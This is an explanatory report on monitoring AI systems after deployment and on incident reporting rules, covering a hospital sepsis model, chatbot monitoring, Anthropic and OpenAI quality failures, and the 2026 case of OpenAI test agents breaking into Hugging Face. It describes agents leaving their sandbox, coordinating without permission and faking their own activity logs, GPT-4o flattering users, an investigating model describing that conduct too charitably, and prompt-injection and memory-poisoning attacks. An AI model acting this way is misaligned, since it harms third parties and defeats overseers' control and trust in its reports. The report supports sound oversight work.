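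The evidence is better for a sudden change in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses complained that there were too many.

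A control chart could have given an earlier warning. In the eight weeks before the first case, the daily share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, and the weekly figures had a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, putting the chart's upper limit at about 10.3%. The share reached 10.6% in the second week after the first case and 15% in the third. These figures pool 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's would vary more. Drawing the chart did not require knowing who had sepsis, but the chart could not have shown whether the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the study did not measure accuracy.

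Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested tuned copies on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. This is an improvement, but the alerts remain a burden because only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when thresholds were set to catch 60% of cases. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get far too many alerts or far too few.

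The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version of the model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the model's measured performance depends heavily on what counts as one prediction. They ran the new version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. When they took the highest score for each patient, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every true one. When they judged each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within eight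 hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Using the highest score makes the model look better, partly because patients without sepsis usually go home sooner and have less time to set off a false alert. The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences. They are also much worse than those from the four health systems, perhaps because of the missing local tuning and the different method. A hospital that switches methods between two reviews could mistake the difference for drift.

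The results by age show how an average can hide a failure.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Share of cases caught | Patients without sepsis who had an alert | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 1% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 9% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |
| All | 1,049 | 62% | 12% | 0.86 |

More than half of the sepsis cases were in patients over 69, and the model was clearly worse at identifying sepsis within that group. The overall AUC hides this because it also rises when the model scores old patients above young ones, which takes little skill when sepsis is ten times as common among the old. In the youngest group the AUC looks excellent, yet the model missed about two thirds of the 54 cases, although that is a small sample. Operators should therefore check error rates for each important group as well as overall. Each extra group means smaller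 samples and more chances of a false alarm, so it makes sense to choose the groups before seeing the results.

### When a model changes the outcomes used to judge it

A model that works can look as if it is failing when people act on its alerts. For example, a model might flag 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the cases, only ten flagged patients develop sepsis. The other 90 alerts look false, even though 30 of those patients would have developed sepsis without treatment.

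*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates the effect with a published model based on hospital records. In a simulation, some of the patients the model flagged received a treatment they had not had in reality, which prevented some of their bad outcomes. The predictions stayed the same, but the measured AUC dropped significantly as treatment became more frequent and more effective. A hospital that took the drop to mean the model had got worse might retrain a good model or switch it off.

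The reverse, a harmful model that still looks accurate, is more dangerous. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly whatever happens, and doctors stop offering them an aggressive treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly, which makes the prediction correct and keeps the AUC high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still pass the usual accuracy checks, and that a fall in AUC after launch is sometimes a good sign.

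Alerts can affect who counts as having the disease. The 2026 study of four health systems counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant difference.

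The cleanest way to avoid such feedback is to run the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to anyone, as the Boston hospitals did. Returning to silent running is hard once staff rely on the alerts. The four health systems could not test both versions silently because they needed a working model for patient care, but they could still run the old version in the background after the new one took over. An operator can also withhold the model's output in a small random share of cases and compare what happens to people. This tests whether the model does any good, which is the more important question. A bank can do this fairly easily, but a hospital would need a strong reason to hide a warning it believes in.

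### How many hospitals monitor their models?

The best national figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a 2024 survey for the US health department. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, but only 58% said they had done so for most or all of them. Another 18% did not know whether they had, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer.

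Monitoring is probably less common than the 79% figure suggests. The question covered "evaluation or monitoring", so a hospital that checked one model once could answer yes. About half of the hospitals did not respond, and although the analysts adjusted for size and similar traits, hospitals that neglect their models may have been less likely to reply. However, the share of hospitals that tested most or all of their models, before or after launch, rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024 for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

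The number of systems to monitor has also grown since then. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 70% of all hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' health or risks, and 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year before. The study didn't measure monitoring, so the 2024 figures remain the best guide to how many hospitals check their models.

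Much therefore depends on what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks of manufacturers. A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers get the FDA's advance approval for a plan that describes future changes to a device and how they will test them. Draft guidance from January 2025 also encouraged makers of AI devices to describe how they would monitor performance after launch, though FDA guidance is not binding. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for monitoring after launch.

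Harm reports sent to the FDA reveal only some of the problems with AI systems. Somebody may report a system that plainly injures a patient, but Price's *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* points out that routine reporting doesn't cover lower accuracy for one group of patients. A sepsis model that gradually gets worse for patients over 69 may never produce an event that anyone thinks to report, so the hospital has to find the decline in its own data.

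## What can be monitored in chatbots and AI agents?

A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but usually no later event shows whether a chatbot's text was right. Suppose the city office's assistant drafts a letter asking a tenant for a missing payslip. Many different letters would be acceptable. One draft may name the wrong month, another may leave out the deadline, and a third may be accurate but so curt that the tenant gives up. Before the office can calculate an error rate, it has to decide which of these count as errors and whether a missing deadline is worse than a curt tone.

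The same request can also produce a different letter tomorrow, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Some of the assistant's work has a checkable answer, such as whether the payslip is in the file, and the office can track the error rate on that work with the control chart described earlier. For everything else, the office has to combine several weaker signals.

### Six signals and what each misses

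The most basic signal is a log of prompts (the instructions and questions a model receives), answers and tool calls. A tool call is a model's request to use other software, such as to search a database or send an email. Staff can use the log to look up what happened in a particular case, but storing conversations does not by itself alert anyone to problems. The log also leaves out what happens outside the software, such as whether a caseworker rewrote a letter the model had drafted before posting it.

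Operators can search large logs with classifiers, models that sort conversations into types such as "gives medical advice". Rare problems are hard to find this way. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious error, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it will correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 8% of its flags are right. Classifiers will also miss any type of problem that nobody thought to define.

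Fixed test prompts come closest to measuring an error rate. The operator sends the same 200 questions every day, each with a known answer, and tracks the score. This can reveal an update that the provider didn't announce. But if the model normally gets 90% right, chance alone typically moves the daily score by about two percentage points, so a real drop of three points is easy to miss on any one day. The test can also become unrepresentative as users start asking about other things.

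People who review a random sample of conversations can notice problems that nobody defined in advance, but a small sample will often miss rare ones. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 200 answers has only an 18% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 answers can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%, and that assumes the reviewer would recognise every error.

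User complaints take little effort to collect and can be very specific. However, a participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues warned that most people ignore automated surveys, and that those who reply tend to be unhappy. People also can't complain about errors they don't notice. For example, a tenant who gets a confident but false explanation of the rules may believe it.

Cost and latency (the time a user waits for an answer) are the easiest signals to collect, because software records them for every request. A sudden jump in cost may mean an agent is repeating the same step. But a wrong answer can be as quick and cheap as a right one, and a change that makes a system faster can also make it worse.

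### One payment in an agent's log

An agent's mistake can begin many steps before it does any harm. Suppose the bank discovers in September that its payments agent has sent $8,400 to a fraudster. An invented log might contain these entries:

| Time | Entry | Use to an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 January, 10:02 | Helper agent opens a supplier's invoice; the log keeps a copy | The copy has a line in white text giving a new account number |
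| 12 January, 10:03 | Helper saves the new number in a memory that all the payment agents share | When the false number got in, and through which agent |
| 3 September, 09:00 | Payments agent starts a task that an accounts clerk scheduled | Who gave the instruction |
| 3 September, 09:01 | Agent reads the supplier's details from memory | Where the account number came from |
| 3 September, 09:01 | Agent writes that the memory is newer than the contract | A possible reason for ignoring the old number |
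| 3 September, 09:02 | Agent calls the payment tool under its own login | Which permissions made the payment possible |
| 3 September, 09:02 | No human approval, since the limit is $10,000 | How much freedom the agent had in practice |

If the bank had only the payment record, the agent would appear to have made up an account number. The bank might then replace the model, but the new model would read the same false number from the same memory. The January entries point to a different repair, which is to stop helper agents from changing supplier details without a check.

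*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging, for security incidents, the full text available to the model, everything it reads from and writes to memory, each tool call and the identity it used, and who delegated the task to whom. It also recommends recording both the autonomy that designers intended and the autonomy the agent actually had, since the two can differ. The list is based on input from 23 experts, and which fields should be compulsory remains an open question.

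Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that an investigator would also need the exact model version, its settings and the state of each tool to rerun the task. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories described the attack, but outsiders could not tell whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. That makes it hard to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

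Even a full log can be hard to interpret. Clocks on different machines may show different times, which makes the order of events uncertain. An entry that gives only a click's position on the screen is of little use until software translates it into "clicked Approve". The log also has to be stored where the agent can't alter it. This precaution looks more necessary since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Visible reasoning, such as the agent's note about the contract, is becoming a weaker signal, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

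### Why Anthropic's tests missed three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

- From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which accidentally made this worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong place.
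- From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into computer code.
- In the same week, new code triggered a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

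Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried changes on a small "canary" group first. The evaluations did not pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. The evaluations were also noisy. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a test of 500 questions sent by the same route will hit the fault about four times. If two of those answers are wrong as a result, the score falls by 0.4 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

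The share of requests also understated how many people the fault affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A user whose request was misrouted was likely to be sent to the same server again, so one programmer could get a run of bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

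Complaints were still the best signal Anthropic had. The first ones, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not investigate until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Plotting complaints and system changes on the same timeline would have made the overlap easier to see.

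Privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault. They reversed the faulty changes between 2 and 12 September, making the last reversal after users reported problems with an older model, Opus 3. The company's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September.

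Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. Those changes did not prevent a second episode in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the cause was again three separate changes, each affecting different users at different times.

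On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, roughly how much the model works on a problem before answering, because some users were waiting too long. Internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, although monitoring latency alone would have shown an improvement. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

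This time the faults were in the products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the faults did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Test prompts sent straight to the API would therefore not have revealed them. An operator has to test the whole product as users get it.

### How good metrics outweighed OpenAI's testers

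On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Results were generally good in its prepared tests and in an A/B test, which compared the new version with the old one among a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

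Those numbers were not fully independent of the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which pushed the model towards answers that people liked. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures, so a model that had learned to flatter could do well in both training and testing. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this general problem as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

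Monitoring after the launch worked much faster than it did for Claude. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI probably caught the fault so quickly largely because flattery is easy to recognise and the update went to everyone within two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure was considerable.

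OpenAI then said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It had previously used its tests for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception mostly to track progress. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an opt-in trial phase for users before some launches, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

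Someone will probably dislike the feel of almost any new version, so testers' hunches should not always be decisive. It is better to follow up such a remark with a quick test of the specific concern. OpenAI could have shown both versions 200 obviously bad plans and counted how often each one praised them.

### What NIST heard from practitioners

In the same weeks, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops, in April and May 2025, to ask practitioners what made AI systems hard to monitor. Thirty-three people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium attended. The center's staff also reviewed 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025. Rao and colleagues published the results in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, which divides monitoring into six categories.

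| Category | Question | A main gap or barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Trusted answers to compare outputs with are scarce |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and is its output good? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
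| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Deceptive behaviour by a model is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Operators do little to track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Across the categories, practitioners also lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods, had few ways to share information about incidents, and found monitoring expensive and qualified staff hard to hire. Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the papers' content, which gave more space to security. This is some evidence that researchers had neglected problems like GPT-4o's flattery, which is neither an attack nor a technical breakdown. However, NIST AI 800-4 catalogues difficulties rather than testing solutions, and its review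 ended before much of the recent growth in agents.

### Who can see which data?

Workshop participants also complained of "information asymmetry". For the city office's assistant, the data might be divided among the three organisations involved roughly like this:

| Organisation | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI company (model provider) | Each request and answer, changes to the model, faults on its servers | Which requests belong to one tenant's case; what the caseworker did with the answer |
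| Software company (application builder) | Its own instructions to the model, whole sessions, tool calls and errors | Why the model's behaviour changed; whether a tenant lost money |
| City office (deployer) | Applications, corrected letters, complaints and final decisions | The model's internal workings; similar faults at other customers |

An AI provider has only a limited view of what agents do with its models. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API. Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests into one task, and it could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. It could follow complete sessions only in Claude Code, its own product.

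Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls. Claude classified the calls, and privacy limits prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. When staff were able to check its classifications, Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds. The true figure could still be higher, because customers may also review an agent's work later, outside Anthropic's view.

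The three organisations could fill some of these gaps by giving each task a random number and attaching it to every request in that task. After a wrong letter, each could look up the number and supply its part of the record without giving the others access to its other records. The office would need to require this in its contracts, because a supplier's privacy promises to customers may otherwise prevent it from sharing logs. The contracts would also need to require suppliers to announce model changes.

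### What does it cost to keep the logs?

A full log of the city office's assistant would contain payslips, bank statements and tenants' explanations of why they fell behind with the rent. The longer the office keeps the log, the more a thief or a curious employee could find. Deleting names only partly protects people. Rao and colleagues note that times and details of activity can be enough to identify someone.

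Short retention can also hinder investigations. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing, which may leave an investigator with no provider log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) pointed out that harms that appear slowly may require longer retention.

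The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, once those rules apply. It does not prescribe log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short to catch a gradually prepared attack. If the bank in the example had kept its logs for exactly six months, it would have deleted the January entries in July, seven weeks before the fraudulent payment.

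Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. An operator could also set different periods for different fields. The bank might delete the full text of conversations after 60 days but keep tool calls, version numbers and memory changes for two years. That would preserve the record of the false account number, and the bank probably has to keep the invoice for its accounting records anyway.

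A company that stores evidence need not publish all of it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause an incident to make a company reveal secrets in its report. They favour reports that use standard categories rather than free text and that give a court more detail than the public. For everyday faults, an operator can ask users to submit the conversation that went wrong, as Anthropic does with a feedback button. Engineers can then read a real example with the user's agreement, although they will hear mostly from people who noticed the error.

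## When must an AI failure be reported, and to whom?

An operator can detect through monitoring that its AI system has failed, but outsiders learn of the failure only if somebody reports it. Most reporting duties apply to an "incident", so the definition of that word determines what companies report and what authorities count. In the broad sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a defined safety limit, and a near miss is an event in which it could have done either. Many laws define an incident much more narrowly.

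Suppose an update makes the city office's assistant misread one type of payslip, and it drafts 400 letters that wrongly tell tenants a document is missing. Caseworkers stop 390 of them. The office posts the other ten. Eight of those tenants phone and sort the problem out, but two lose a month's rent support. The number of incidents depends on who is counting:

| What counts | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
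| Harm or near harm, as in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports | 400 |
| Actual harm, as in the definition of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 2 |
| Serious harm, as in the EU AI Act | Probably 0, unless the lost support breaches a duty that protects fundamental rights |
| One fault, however many people it affects | 1 |

The 390 letters that caseworkers stopped are near misses. They have the same cause as the two harmful letters but are far more common, so they show much sooner which payslip the assistant misreads. They also show how much the office depends on its caseworkers. But near misses are harder to count fairly because someone must judge what would have happened otherwise, and most of those 390 tenants might also have phoned. If the office adds a second check, near misses may go up while harm goes down, so a rising count isn't necessarily bad news.

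### Four sets of rules

The main reporting rules for AI in the EU, California and New York differ in almost every respect.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | Four types of "critical safety incident" | Same definition as SB 53 |
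| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
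| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start date | In practice, 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Underlying legal duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

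Article 73 depends on the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus postponed those rules. Until they apply, a company whose hiring software breaches fundamental rights has no practical duty to report the breach under Article 73, although other laws may require it to. The AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply.

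California's definition covers four types of event. In the first, someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), causing death or injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk materialises, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In the third, a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but this doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

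Only that last type can cover a near miss. Under the first type, stealing the weights of even the most capable model in the world would not be a critical safety incident if nobody had yet been hurt. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that model theft and loss of control should be reportable even without harm. Governments would find out about mass casualties anyway, so a law limited to such events gives them little new information.

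The reports can also lack detail. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a report under SB 53 must include the incident's date, its nature and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. The state can share the report with other authorities, but the public can't obtain it under California's public records law. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could mention an incident, but they are a poor substitute for a prompt incident report.

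### Gaps in definitions and detection

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions, monitoring practices and reporting templates in use. They found no agreement on whether potential harm counts as an incident, or on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If a faulty model runs in 200 companies, a regulator could receive one report from its provider, 200 from the deployers, or none if each deployer saw only a small problem.

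Templates have similar weaknesses. The European Commission's draft has fields for when an incident started, when it ended and when somebody detected it, but doesn't define those dates. In the rent example, the incident could end when the supplier fixes the assistant, or weeks later when the last tenant gets the missing money. The Commission's form focuses on identifying the product, while the OECD's focuses on how people were using it. Sidhu and colleagues attribute these differences to disagreement about what the reports are for. A regulator deciding which cases to investigate can work with a short report, but an analyst looking for common causes needs much more detail.

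The delay between the start of an incident and its discovery can matter more than the legal deadline for reporting it. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. A developer that discovers an incident after one day must therefore report it by day 16, while one that takes 60 days has until day 75. A developer that never notices an incident may never have to report it.

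Sidhu and colleagues want operators to keep average detection time short, with targets that depend on a system's risk. Automated alerts will not be enough. In a study the paper cites of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Yet when Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers, only six included an explicit reporting channel. Companies may have channels that their frameworks don't mention, but someone who notices a problem needs to be able to find one.

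### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them in an isolated environment. The technical report that OpenAI later published includes several early warnings:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
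| Around 26 May | A team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | That OpenAI team |
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 and 6 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and rebuild it | OpenAI's responders; JFrog, the software's developer |
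| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test | OpenAI's responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved | Hugging Face |
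| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the break-in first. It shut the break-in down without help days before OpenAI linked it to its own test, KQED reported. OpenAI made that link about nine days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after one of its teams first saw agents behaving this way.

OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board in early July or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in its software within a day. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting software flaws, but there was apparently no comparable routine for reporting agents that coordinate without permission. OpenAI has since begun to write one, with set severity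 levels and named decision-makers.

OpenAI publicly disclosed its role a day after finding the evidence, sooner than the ordinary deadline under any of the four sets of rules. Earlier reporting would have helped only if it had covered the near misses. If the takeover of the internal service on 5 July had been reportable within 72 hours, an authority would have known about it by 8 July, three days before the break-in began. Somebody there would still have had to read the report, see why it mattered and persuade OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

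### Did California law require a report?

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The office added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena had reached the same view, more tentatively, in July. Nobody was hurt, which ruled out three of the four types of incident. Every part of the case for the fourth was uncertain. The test was designed to measure hacking skills rather than provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for deliberate tests arguably did not apply. But it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or merely used every available means to complete their task. It was harder still to show that an intrusion with limited damage had materially increased the risk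 of a catastrophe.

Evidence published later in August, 16 days after the hearing, strengthened the case for deception. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had researched ways to fake or delete the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records it examined contained some successful fakery, all of it on a small scale. The condition about catastrophic risk remains hard to satisfy, but the sequence supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection, that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether it had to file the first report.

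They would make reporting depend on how much an event is likely to change what governments know about AI risks. Unexpected behaviour, a safety failure or an advanced skill in hacking or biology could then be enough to require a report. This would produce many more reports, and each would take time to write and read. They suggest a simple notice at first, a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem, and a quicker timetable only for the most severe cases. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a two-line notice on 5 July would have taken OpenAI very little work.

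### What METR could examine

OpenAI let three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR (two) and Redwood Research (one) work at its offices for six days in July and August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

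The researchers ended up with unusually rich evidence. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI supplied a much broader one, and they estimate that the final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though not the description of the investigation's scope and terms. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important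 to their conclusions. They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away.

Three people could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

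METR's findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but they provide little evidence of how OpenAI responded. The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings of its investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

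The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgments in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations. According to The Decoder, METR had argued shortly before the first visit that independent investigations should also look for root causes and test whether the developer's planned repairs would work.

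### The legal response so far

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, also says California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The outcome matters beyond the state because New York and Illinois have copied SB 53's definition.

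California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, and sued the company on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports his two main allegations: that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and that developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question. That could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53, which is at most $1 million per violation.

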